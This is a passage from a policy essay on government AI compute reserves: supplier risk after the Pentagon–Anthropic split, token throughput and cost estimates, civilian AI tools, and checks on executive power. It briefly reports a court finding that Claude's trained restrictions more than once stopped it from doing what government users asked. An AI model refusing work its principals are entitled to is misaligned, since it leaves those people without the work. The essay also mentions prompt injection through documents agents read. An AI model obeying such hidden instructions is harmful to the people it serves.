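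The D.C. Circuit found that this did not end the developer's influence. Judge Katsas noted in the court's September opinion that restrictions trained into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Those restrictions remain in the weights after the developer hands the weights over. The Pentagon also needs new versions because it cannot rely on systems that are, in the court's words, "trapped in amber" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). A ministry in this position should test every new version on its own work and keep the old one until the new one passes.

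### What happened when a supplier was dropped

The Pentagon's break with Anthropic is the best evidence of what happens when such an arrangement ends. The department gave its offices 180 days from 6 March to remove Claude, and the model kept working in the meantime. The Intercept cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Claude in March in the bombing of Iran. Anthropic had offered to keep supplying its models at nominal cost during the transition, for as long as the government allowed it.

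On 10 September, about a week after the 180 days ran out, Emil Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also reports his view that relying on one model would have been a mistake even without the dispute. The move took a very well-funded department more than six months, even though the old supplier was willing to help. It might have gone much worse if Anthropic had cancelled the contract and been able to switch off the model.

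The eight agreements may well cover this in clauses that are still secret. A civilian department negotiating its own agreement should ask for the right to keep running the installed version for a year after the contract ends, with engineers available to fix faults.

The Pentagon has also added suppliers to GenAI.mil, its platform for unclassified work. The platform launched in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026 (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). Grok and ChatGPT joined on 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). ChatGPT first had to go through months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). A government that waits for a crisis before choosing a second model will therefore probably get it too late.

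It is unclear whether the platform could support the housing ministry's agents, even though it has many users. The War Department said in May that staff had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents on it. But one official told Vincent that GenAI.mil had no API access and that they could not build agents there. The official said that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes with Claude at home. The two accounts may refer to different kinds of agent, and one official's experience may not be typical. Still, the ministry would need agents that can search its files and run calculations, so a chat window alone would not be enough.

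### A publicly funded national model

The British government has given Cosine, a private company in London, 500,000 GPU hours on Isambard-AI to train a coding model built and owned in the UK (Tarre, 2026, *UK backs Cosine with GPU hours for sovereign AI push*). Cosine's software can run inside a customer's own systems without an internet connection, which suits defence and other sensitive work.

Isambard-AI's 5,448 chips could together supply 500,000 GPU hours in less than four days. Training a frontier model on 20,000 chips for two months would take about 29 million GPU hours, nearly 60 times as many. Cosine may well build a good specialised model with its share, but a coding assistant is a poor substitute for a general model that can weigh evidence on rents.

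Public money also doesn't guarantee public control. Cosine is a private company, and the government has an option to invest in its next funding round. If ministers want a model that nobody can withdraw, they should require a copy of the weights and a permanent licence to use them in exchange for computing time. They could also ask to see the training data, which few other developers would show them.

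| Source of the model | Who can withdraw it | Who updates it | What the government can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights on government machines | Nobody outside the government can remove the copy | The government, using new releases or its own training | The weights and the model's behaviour, but rarely the training data |
| Claude as deployed for the Pentagon | The government; Anthropic can stop supplying new versions | Anthropic, with approval from the government and the cloud provider | The model's behaviour, before deployment |
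| ChatGPT under OpenAI's February deal | Either side, under the contract | OpenAI, which also updates the safeguards | Unclear, because the oversight section is secret |
| Cosine's national model | Depends on the contract | Probably Cosine | Depends on the contract |

A sensible government would use a closed model for everyday work if it could get one on decent terms, and keep an open-weight model installed and tested in case it lost access. How much analysis it could produce would then depend on the reserve's chips.

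### From chips to memos

Models read and write in tokens, which are fragments of words, and 1,000 tokens make about 750 words of English. A two-page memo might contain only 1,300 tokens, but agents write far more than that as they produce notes, calculations and drafts and check each other's work. An allowance of one million output tokens per checked memo is generous for a simple question but may be too small for a hard one.

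Suppose a government has 500 chips and each produces 1,000 output tokens a second. In a day they would produce:

500 × 1,000 × 86,400 = 43.2 billion tokens

At one million tokens each, that is 43,200 memos a day, more than any government could read. A government would do better to use more tokens on each question, for example by having agents redo an analysis with different data and look for mistakes.

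The assumed speed is too high for the best open models. SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K2.6* measures speed on requests with about 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. Nvidia's GB300, the fastest chip tested, processed 5,601 tokens a second, and AMD's MI355X, the slowest, processed 2,831. These figures count both input and output. Only about one token in nine is output, so the GB300 generates about 622 output tokens a second and the MI355X about 315.

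Agents may produce even less, because they keep rereading their notes. SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K3* covers the newer model and uses recorded work by coding agents, which is closer to what the housing ministry would need. In August 2026 each GB300 handled 8,047 tokens a second and each MI355X handled 1,622, again counting both input and output. The GB300's total is higher than it was with Kimi K2.6, partly because the chips store much of what they have already processed instead of processing it again.

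SemiAnalysis does not report what share of Kimi K3's tokens are output. The low cases below assume that an agent writes about one token for every 100 it reads, as it would if it reread 50,000 tokens before writing each 500-token step.

| Case | Output tokens per chip per second | Output per day from 500 chips | Memos per day | Agents writing 50 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumption | 1,000 | 43.2 billion | 43,200 | 10,000 |
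| High: Kimi K2.6, GB300 | 622 | 26.9 billion | 26,900 | 6,200 |
| Middle: Kimi K2.6, MI355X | 315 | 13.6 billion | 13,600 | 3,100 |
| Low: Kimi K3, GB300, heavy reading | 80 | 3.5 billion | 3,500 | 800 |
| Lowest: Kimi K3, MI355X, heavy reading | 16 | 0.7 billion | 700 | 160 |

The estimated number of memos depends even more on which tokens count toward a memo than on the chip. If a memo's million tokens included everything the agents read, 500 GB300 chips running Kimi K3 could produce about 348,000 memos a day instead of 3,500. A government planning a reserve should therefore first run a few real questions and measure how many tokens they use.

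A simpler model could produce much more. According to StorageReview's *NVIDIA Sets MLPerf Inference v6.0 Records with Blackwell Ultra Platform*, 288 Nvidia chips reached "millions of tokens per second" on DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from January 2025. Even two million tokens per second would be about 7,000 per chip. This was a record attempt, and few officials would now choose DeepSeek-R1 for difficult advice, but a reserve could use simpler models for jobs such as sorting documents.

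Older chips can be a poor choice for the largest models. In SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Chip comparison*, with each user receiving about 107 tokens a second, a GB300 handled 11,814 tokens a second and an H200, an earlier Nvidia chip, only 70. One reason is that Kimi K3 needs 1.4 terabytes of memory at half a byte per weight, more than a standard server with eight H200s has. The gap would probably shrink if users accepted slower answers. Isambard-AI has 5,448 chips of the same generation as the H200. At the tested speed, that many H200s would handle only as many tokens as 32 GB300s. A government using such a machine for analysis might get better results from a smaller model.

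### Sharing the chips among agents

The starting assumption gives 500,000 tokens a second in total. Divided among 10,000 agents working at the same time, that is 50 tokens a second each, or about 37 words. An agent writing at that speed would need more than five and a half hours to produce a million tokens:

1,000,000 ÷ 50 = 20,000 seconds

Adding chips would let more agents work at once, but it would not necessarily make any one of them faster. If the housing minister wanted an answer by lunchtime, the ministry could divide the question among ten agents. The writing would take a little over half an hour if all ten could work at the same time, but in practice it would take longer because some steps have to wait for others. For example, an agent cannot check a cost estimate before another has made it.

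In the high case, 10,000 agents would get about 31 tokens a second each. In the low case with GB300 chips, they would get only four each, and it would be better to queue most of them.

The ministry needs far fewer agents than this. Fifty agents, each writing 50 tokens a second, would produce 2,500 tokens a second. That would take about four GB300 chips in the high case and 31 in the low case, so the single rack of 72 chips in the earlier examples should be enough. With AMD's chips in the lowest case, the ministry would need about 154 chips.

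### The reserve compared with a leading developer

By Nvidia's rated speeds, a GB300 is worth about 2.5 H100s, so a reserve of 500 GB300s would equal about 1,250 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025. The reserve would have had about 0.07% of that capacity, and OpenAI could have done a full day of the reserve's work in about a minute. OpenAI's capacity has almost certainly grown since then.

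A reserve of this size could give several departments a dependable service, because policy analysis needs little compute compared with training frontier models or a national effort to automate research. The reserve could not support either of those. If a crisis required much more compute, the government would have to turn to the developers. Moving 1% of OpenAI's research chips, as in the earlier example of IFP's plan, would free about seven times the reserve's total capacity.

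### Paying for chips that wait

The prices in SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K3* imply that a GB300 costs about $2.30 an hour to own and run. At that rate, 500 chips would cost about $10 million a year:

500 × 8,760 hours × $2.30 ≈ $10.1 million

This price is for very large cloud companies, and a government would probably pay more. At the $12 an hour that SpaceX was charging for small clusters, renting the chips would cost about $52.6 million a year.

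The analysis itself is cheap. At the large companies' costs, a million output tokens would come to about $1 in the high case and $26 in the lowest. The main expense is keeping chips available when nobody is using them. If officials used them a tenth of the time, the idle time would cost between $9 million and $47 million a year. Idle chips use less electricity, but the government would still pay for the hardware and building.

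Researchers could use the chips in the meantime if they accepted that officials might interrupt them. Many AI jobs can regularly save their progress in files called checkpoints. When officials needed the machines, the operator would stop the research, load the government's model and later restart each job from its last checkpoint. If jobs saved their progress every hour, an interruption without warning would lose about half an hour of work per chip on average. For 500 chips, that is 250 GPU hours, or about $575 at the lower price.

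Suppose researchers used the chips 80% of the time, and their work was worth half the normal price because officials could interrupt it. At the lower price, the yearly cost of keeping the reserve available would fall from about $9 million to $5 million:

$10.1 million × (0.9 − 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ $5 million

At SpaceX's price, it would fall from $47 million to $26 million. Unless the researchers paid, the Treasury would still spend the full amount, but part of that money would provide the public with useful research. The 20% extra capacity in the American blueprint serves a similar purpose.

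Only some research suits interruptible computing time. A team with its own deadline may refuse it, and a large training run that needs all 500 chips cannot simply continue on half of them. Smaller, independent experiments would be easier to stop and restart. The operator could also keep one rack permanently running the government's model for everyday questions and lend out the other 428 chips. Officials would then have a service they used every week, and that rack could start on an urgent question while the operator cleared research off the other chips.

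This would be harder on classified networks, because most outside researchers cannot use them. The government would need to find its own interruptible work there, such as translating old documents or testing new models, or let more of the chips sit idle.

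## Who in government would use the capacity, and who would check them

Civil servants in the United States and Britain already use AI to search, sort, summarise and draft in their policy work, mostly with companies' models and computers. There is little evidence on how well it helps them choose between policies. In most civilian departments, slow approvals and a shortage of skilled staff limit this work more than a shortage of chips does. A compute reserve could still be useful in a crisis, but it would also give the executive an advantage over the legislatures, auditors and courts that are meant to check it.

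### The tools civilian officials already use

USAi, which GSA runs for other agencies, is the civilian counterpart of GenAI.mil. GSA launched it in August 2025 so that agencies could try AI models for free. MeriTalk (2026) reported in June that more than 25 agencies were using it and that GSA planned to add 60 more by the end of the year. The models come from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. According to GSA, they run in cloud environments authorised under FedRAMP, the federal security programme for cloud services, and an agency can reach all of them through one API.

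USAi's main attraction is that GSA handles the security approval. Before staff can use a new system, an agency normally has to grant it an "authority to operate", which can take months. Ryan Palmer, who leads GSA's AI architecture, says the platform spares agencies this process (Bracken, 2026, *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?*). Like NAIRR, USAi also makes losing one supplier less disruptive. Claude was missing from the platform from Trump's February order until after Lin's injunction in March (GSA, 2026), but agencies could presumably use the other companies' models.

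Federal agencies are starting to pay for AI according to how much they use. GSA now charges them a platform fee for USAi plus the cost of their usage (Will 2026, *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says*). Companies are moving the same way in OneGov, GSA's programme for buying software on behalf of the whole government. OpenAI replaced its flat fee with usage-based pricing in September 2026 (Robles 2026, *GSA unveils new, token-based OneGov discount with OpenAI*). Anthropic's 2025 deal for all three branches cost $1 (GSA 2025). In October 2026, Anthropic agreed to take 40% off the price of tokens, with no minimum purchase (Wilkinson 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*).

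A discount does not reserve capacity. Usage-based prices also create a new risk that a department could run out of money for AI in a crisis while the developer still had chips to spare, because a few dozen agents working all week use far more tokens than officials asking occasional questions.

The British equivalent is Humphrey, a set of tools built by a government team called the Incubator for AI. One tool, Consult, sorts public responses to government consultations into themes. Its developers used OpenAI's GPT-4 on Microsoft's cloud, according to UKAuthority's *i.AI claims early success for Consult AI tool*. Another tool, Parlex, searches parliamentary debates and had more than 700 active users by mid-2026.

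Humphrey also included Redbox, a general assistant with over 6,000 users. The Incubator for AI retired it in 2025 because departments could by then get Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini. Britain gave up its own tool for products that two American companies control. *From Redbox to DBT Assist* (Dennen and Chernbumroong, 2026) explains that the Department for Business and Trade kept its version, now called DBT Assist, because it had spent two years adapting the tool for staff who handle Official Sensitive material.

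### How well AI sorts and drafts

Consult is a good example of a task that suits AI. Central government receives about 23 million answers to consultation questions a year, and the Incubator for AI estimates that sorting them by hand takes 75,000 working days and costs £20 million. Suppose a model needs 1,000 tokens to read and sort each answer. At the speed SemiAnalysis measured for Kimi K2.6 on Nvidia's GB300, a year's worth would take:

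23 million × 1,000 ÷ 5,601 ÷ 3,600 ≈ 1,140 GPU hours

One rack of 72 chips could do this in 16 hours. Even at SpaceX's $12 per GPU hour, it would cost less than $14,000, although people would still have to check the results.

In Consult's first live test, experts also reviewed the responses by hand and agreed with most of the AI's choices. The tool scored 0.76 out of 1 on F1, which combines the share of its labels that were right with the share of the right labels it found. The Incubator for AI judged that the differences between the AI's and the experts' choices barely affected the ranking of themes. The UK government's *Innovation and prototyping* reports that Consult has since supported 38 live consultations in 10 departments and credits it with saving millions of pounds. Such claims need some caution, because the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, warned in May 2026 that weak evidence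 on AI productivity was shaping public spending decisions (Markson, 2026, *Public sector AI productivity claims 'require more robust evidence'*).

Reviewing evidence is harder than sorting comments, and closer to what the housing ministry would need. In early 2024, the Behavioural Insights Team, a British research company, tested the use of AI for this task for two government departments. Two researchers worked separately from the same brief to review the evidence on how the spread of technology affects British growth and productivity. One worked without AI, while the other used several AI tools and checked their output by hand.

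The AI-assisted review took 90.5 hours and the human-only one 117.75, a saving of 23%, according to PublicTechnology's *Government reveals AI vs human tests for policy reports but who won* (2025). Most of the saving came in the analysis phase, which took 34 hours without AI and about 15 with it, a reduction of 56%. However, DSIT's *AI-assisted vs human-only evidence review* reports that the first AI draft was less fluent and needed more revision.

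The experiment had only one researcher on each side, so it cannot separate the effect of the AI from the difference between two people, and DSIT warns against generalising from it. Models have also improved a lot since early 2024, so the measured time saving is probably out of date, but officials would still need to check the output for errors.

*Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025) describes a preregistered controlled experiment with mixed results. On questions about documents, human judges scored the answers of staff with AI 17% higher than those of staff without it, and staff with AI improved their completion time by 34%. On a data analysis task, staff with AI scored 12% lower on quality and were no faster. A department that tested AI only on summaries might therefore wrongly trust it with cost estimates.

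More recent evidence supports this. The British Foreign Office commissioned K4DD, a programme that prepares evidence for diplomats and aid officials, to pilot AI tools. Avis (2026) reports that researchers tried three kinds of tool on 19 real pieces of work. The tools helped in the early stages but were of limited use on complex questions with several parts, and most policy questions are of this kind.

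### How well AI judges policy options

None of these tests measured whether AI led officials to choose a better policy. In *Evaluating an AI Evidence Intermediary to Improve Research Use*, de Silva (2026) describes AI's effect on the use of evidence in policymaking as untested and plans a trial with Sri Lankan officials that will run until 2028.

Decisions are hard to judge partly because a good one can turn out badly, and its effects may take years to appear. A ministry could start with past decisions whose results it knows, and ask some officials to advise on them with AI and others without. Judges who did not know which officials had used AI could then compare the advice. The results would need to be unpublished, since the model's training data might otherwise include them.

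Judging options also involves values. A rent cap helps existing tenants but does some harm to people still looking for a home, and computing cannot determine how much each group should count. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *When Federal Agencies Pick AI Vendors, They Are Buying Different Policy Interpretations*, argue that an agency's choice of supplier can change how it reads its own policies. Running the same question through two developers' models would at least show officials where the answer depended on the model.

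Tech Policy Press' *A Judicial Wakeup Call on Government by AI* recommends using AI to review literature, set out competing views and find weaknesses in a draft rule, but only as far as accountable officials can meaningfully review the work. This is a sensible limit. A ministry with twenty policy staff could not meaningfully review thousands of memos a day, so a reserve that could produce that many would be mostly wasted on it. The staff would get more from a few memos that AI agents had checked many times.

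### Whether chips are the main limit

Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) draws on official inventories and interviews with federal technologists. It finds that a shortage of skilled staff, a cautious culture, difficulties with procurement and funding, and low public trust hold back government use of AI. This suggests that a lack of chips is not the main obstacle.

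Even so, use of AI is growing quickly. In 2025, 41 agencies reported more than 3,600 uses, five times as many as in 2023. Large agencies reported 76% of them, and nearly 60% of uses with a known status were still in the pilot stage or earlier. Staffing has not kept up. Since the start of 2025, the government had advertised only 160 full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise. Agencies must also start planning their budgets a year and a half before the money becomes available, and by then a model may be several generations old.

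Vaintrob (2025), in *The AI Adoption Gap*, reached a similar diagnosis a year earlier. Her list of causes leaves out a lack of chips but includes scarce talent, old computer systems, legal burdens and incentives that punish officials for failed experiments more than they reward success. She expects the gap with the private sector to widen, because organisations that use AI well gain money and experience that help them use it better.

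For classified work, however, secure chips are a bottleneck, according to Mahmood (2026), in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a paper for the America First Policy Institute. Brookings could not cover this work because the Pentagon and some intelligence agencies are exempt from the inventories. In 2025 US Central Command, which runs American wars in the Middle East, acquired 28 H100 chips for classified work. Its chief data officer said he knew of nobody else in the Defense Department with as much classified computing power. By Nvidia's rated speeds, 28 H100s equal about 11 GB300s. On the earlier estimates, fifty policy agents would need between four and 31 GB300s, so Central Command might have struggled to support them.

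Mahmood wants Congress to fund secure data centres with the equivalent of at least 100,000 H100s, perhaps within 18 months. That is 80 times the capacity of the 500-chip reserve in the earlier example, and intelligence and military work would presumably take most of it. He also reports that some agencies are delaying AI agents for security reasons. More chips would not stop an attacker from hiding instructions in a document that an agent will read, such as a response to a public consultation.

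A department that received a rack of chips tomorrow would probably wait longer for permission to use it on an unclassified question about rents than it had waited for the chips. The cheapest improvement would be to connect the reserve to a platform that agencies have already approved. GSA could add an open-weight model to USAi, run it on government chips, and send requests to it whenever a company's service was full or withdrawn, so officials would keep using the same tool.

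Vaintrob worries that slow adoption now will lead to rushed adoption later, when agencies in a crisis skip testing and safeguards. Demand for computing would then jump within days, and a shortage of chips could become the main limit, even if nobody had needed more the month before. That is a good reason to buy a modest reserve, but only if some officials have been using it all along.

### Finding specialists in a crisis

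A department may also lack people who can set up the agents and recognise when they have gone wrong. Vaintrob proposes "emergency teams" of AI experts whom the government could borrow after a crisis or a sudden change in priorities.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Building AI Surge Capacity* found that most people with the relevant security expertise work outside government, and that federal hiring typically takes months, while a crisis would leave only days. It recommends a National AI Reserve Corps of experts who already have security clearances, and "zero-hour" contracts that a department could activate immediately. The institute had cyberattacks and biological threats in mind, but the same corps could help a finance ministry set up agents during a bank run.

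Mahmood's version would build on the US Tech Force, a federal programme that recruits about 1,000 technical fellows at a time for one or two years and received over 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month. He suggests adding a part-time Tech Force Reserve, whose members could work for the government for up to 130 days a year without leaving their companies. This would partly avoid the pay problem, since federal salaries stop at about $250,000 and the median software engineer at an AI company earns over $500,000.

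Many part-time specialists would have a conflict of interest because they would come from the developers whose models they were helping the government use. An engineer from OpenAI could safely fix a broken agent at the Treasury, but should not decide which company's model the Treasury uses or see analysis of a bill to regulate AI. Employers might also want their specialists back during the same crisis in which the government needs them. A reserve corps would need an agreement requiring companies to release people when called, similar to the agreement needed for chips.

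Few of these specialists would know much about housing or banking. Departments would have to pair them with experienced officials, and the two groups would need to practise together before an emergency.

### How a reserve could strengthen the executive

Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* argues that AI could weaken the checks on governments even if the AI works as intended. The paper focuses on the military, intelligence, surveillance and law enforcement, where governments have exclusive powers and often act in secret.

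The argument is that governments depend on people who can refuse or delay an unlawful order, as some South Korean commanders did during the constitutional crisis of 2024. AI may replace many of those people and remove much of the friction that makes a large bureaucracy slow to abuse its power. Outsiders would struggle to provide the same check, because legislatures often lack access and expertise, and contracts often forbid companies to keep records of how the government uses their models. Forethought fears that, in the extreme case, a leader could use AI to carry out a coup.

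Chips are general-purpose, so a government could use a reserve to test a rent cap one day and to search tenants' messages for signs of protest the next. If it used an open-weight model, no outside company could notice or refuse. Forethought's proposals therefore matter more for a reserve on government premises than for an ordinary account with a developer. Still, comparing rent policies is very different from staging a coup, and a few hundred chips would add little to the powers of a modern state.

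Even in ordinary politics, a ministry with thousands of AI agents could answer every criticism of its bill in detail, while a committee with a small staff could barely read all the answers. Vaintrob makes the related point that power can shift towards whichever part of government uses AI best, even if no one intends it. The ministry could also run its analysis forty times with different assumptions and publish only the most favourable result.

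### Testing the safeguards

Forethought recommends that legislatures and courts use more AI, and that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive for Congress, get more capacity to examine AI in national security. OneGov offered Claude to all three branches, but when Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, GSA ended the whole agreement, including for Congress and the courts, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Trump directs government to ‘immediately cease’ using Anthropic technology* (2026). A legislature that gets its AI through an executive agency can lose it because of an executive decision, so it needs its own contract or a legally protected share of the reserve.

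Courts probably need less computing, because judges rely on the two sides to present the evidence. But a tenants' group suing the government might have far fewer AI agents than the Justice Department, and giving judges more computing would not correct that.

Forethought also wants comprehensive logs of government AI use, with the legal status of federal records. Current guidance falls well short of this. In August 2026, the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026) advised agencies that using AI does not in itself create a federal record. Results that an agency never acts on are probably not records, and keeping a log inside the AI system does not make it one. Even when an agent's notes are records, an agency may be able to destroy them once the next document exists. In the forty-run example, the ministry might lawfully discard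 the other thirty-nine.

The technology for keeping logs is available. When GSA built its early AI tools, managers wanted to see how their organisations were using them, according to U.S. Digital Corps' *Accelerating government AI adoption with USAi*. Confidentiality is harder, since officials may stop asking awkward questions if they expect the questions to appear in a newspaper. Each month, the reserve could publish which office used how many chips and for what general purpose. It could seal the questions and answers for several years but let auditors with the right clearances read them at any time.

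Agencies do not always follow published rules on AI. The White House budget office requires them to explain how they manage the risks of "high-impact" AI, meaning AI that is the main basis for important decisions. Brookings found that more than 85% of such uses in operation in 2025 lacked some of the required information. The operator of a reserve would have a better means of enforcement than the budget office, because it could refuse to start a job until the department had filed the required information.

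The reserve works only if its operator can refuse requests. The plan for a National Strategic Computing Reserve separates the body that approves allocations from the office that runs the machines, but both would belong to the executive branch. If a president can dismiss the members of an allocation board, they may find it hard to refuse him. Fixed shares set by law would be safer than case-by-case decisions, and Congress's staff could control the accounts for its share. A president could still order someone to shut down the machines, but he would have to do it openly.

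In Britain the risk is more immediate, because the government normally controls a majority in the House of Commons. If the Cabinet Office allocated a new share of AIRR for policy analysis, as suggested earlier, the executive would decide who could check its work. Parliament could ask for a separate portion for the National Audit Office and the House of Commons Library, which researches questions for members of all parties.

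### Leaving the capacity with developers

Refusing to build a reserve would not keep power dispersed. Vaintrob warns that AI companies could use their position as suppliers to avoid oversight, influence policy and, in the extreme, subvert democracy. A government with no technical staff or computers of its own would find it hard to tell when this was happening, for example if it asked a developer's model to assess a law that would cost the developer billions.

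Forethought accepts that AI could also concentrate power inside companies, but considers governments a special case because of their size and monopoly on legitimate violence. However, developers have far more chips than the 500 the reserve would have.

These dangers call for different sizes of reserve. A few hundred chips would let a government check a developer's advice with a model that the developer does not control, while adding little to its ability to watch or coerce people. The secure data centres Mahmood wants would add more to that ability, and Congress should settle the rules on surveillance before it pays for them. Sharing even a small reserve between the branches would also make it harder for a developer to mislead the government, because two institutions would be running their own analysis.

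### A week with one reserve and two claims on it

Suppose a cyberattack shuts down several large American banks on a Monday. The Treasury wants Congress to vote by Friday on a temporary guarantee for all bank deposits, including those above the normal insurance limit of $250,000. It asks for the whole 500-chip reserve. The House Financial Services Committee, which has to examine the bill, also wants to use the reserve.

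If the Treasury controlled the reserve, the committee would probably get none of it until after the vote. Even officials acting in good faith would regard stopping the bank run as more urgent than answering questions about it.

Now suppose the law gives Congress 36 chips at all times, divided equally between the committee's majority and minority staff. The division matters because a majority from the president's own party may not want to look very hard. With GB300 chips and the cautious estimate from the earlier table, in which each produces 80 output tokens a second, the reserve could do this much work:

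| User | Chips | Agents writing 50 tokens a second | Memos a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury and other departments | 464 | 742 | 3,200 |
| Committee majority | 18 | 29 | 124 |
| Committee minority | 18 | 29 | 124 |

The Treasury would gain only 8% more capacity by taking over Congress's chips, and it could not read 3,200 memos a day anyway. There is little reason to let it claim the chips, even in an emergency.

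The committee's agents could read the bill and study past guarantees, but they could not estimate the cost without confidential bank data held by the Treasury and the regulators. The reserve's rules should therefore require a department that uses it to prepare a bill to send cleared committee staff the data and assumptions along with the bill. If the Treasury sent them on Wednesday morning, the committee would have two days to test alternatives, such as guaranteeing deposits only up to $1 million.

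The two sets of staff might reach different estimates. The difference would be useful if the staff could trace it to an assumption, such as how many customers would withdraw their money without a full guarantee. Members could then debate that assumption before voting. If they had no time to settle it, they could make the guarantee expire after 30 days and require a second vote.

After the crisis, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) could open the sealed records. If the Treasury had produced a dozen cost estimates and sent Congress only the lowest, GAO could report this before the second vote.
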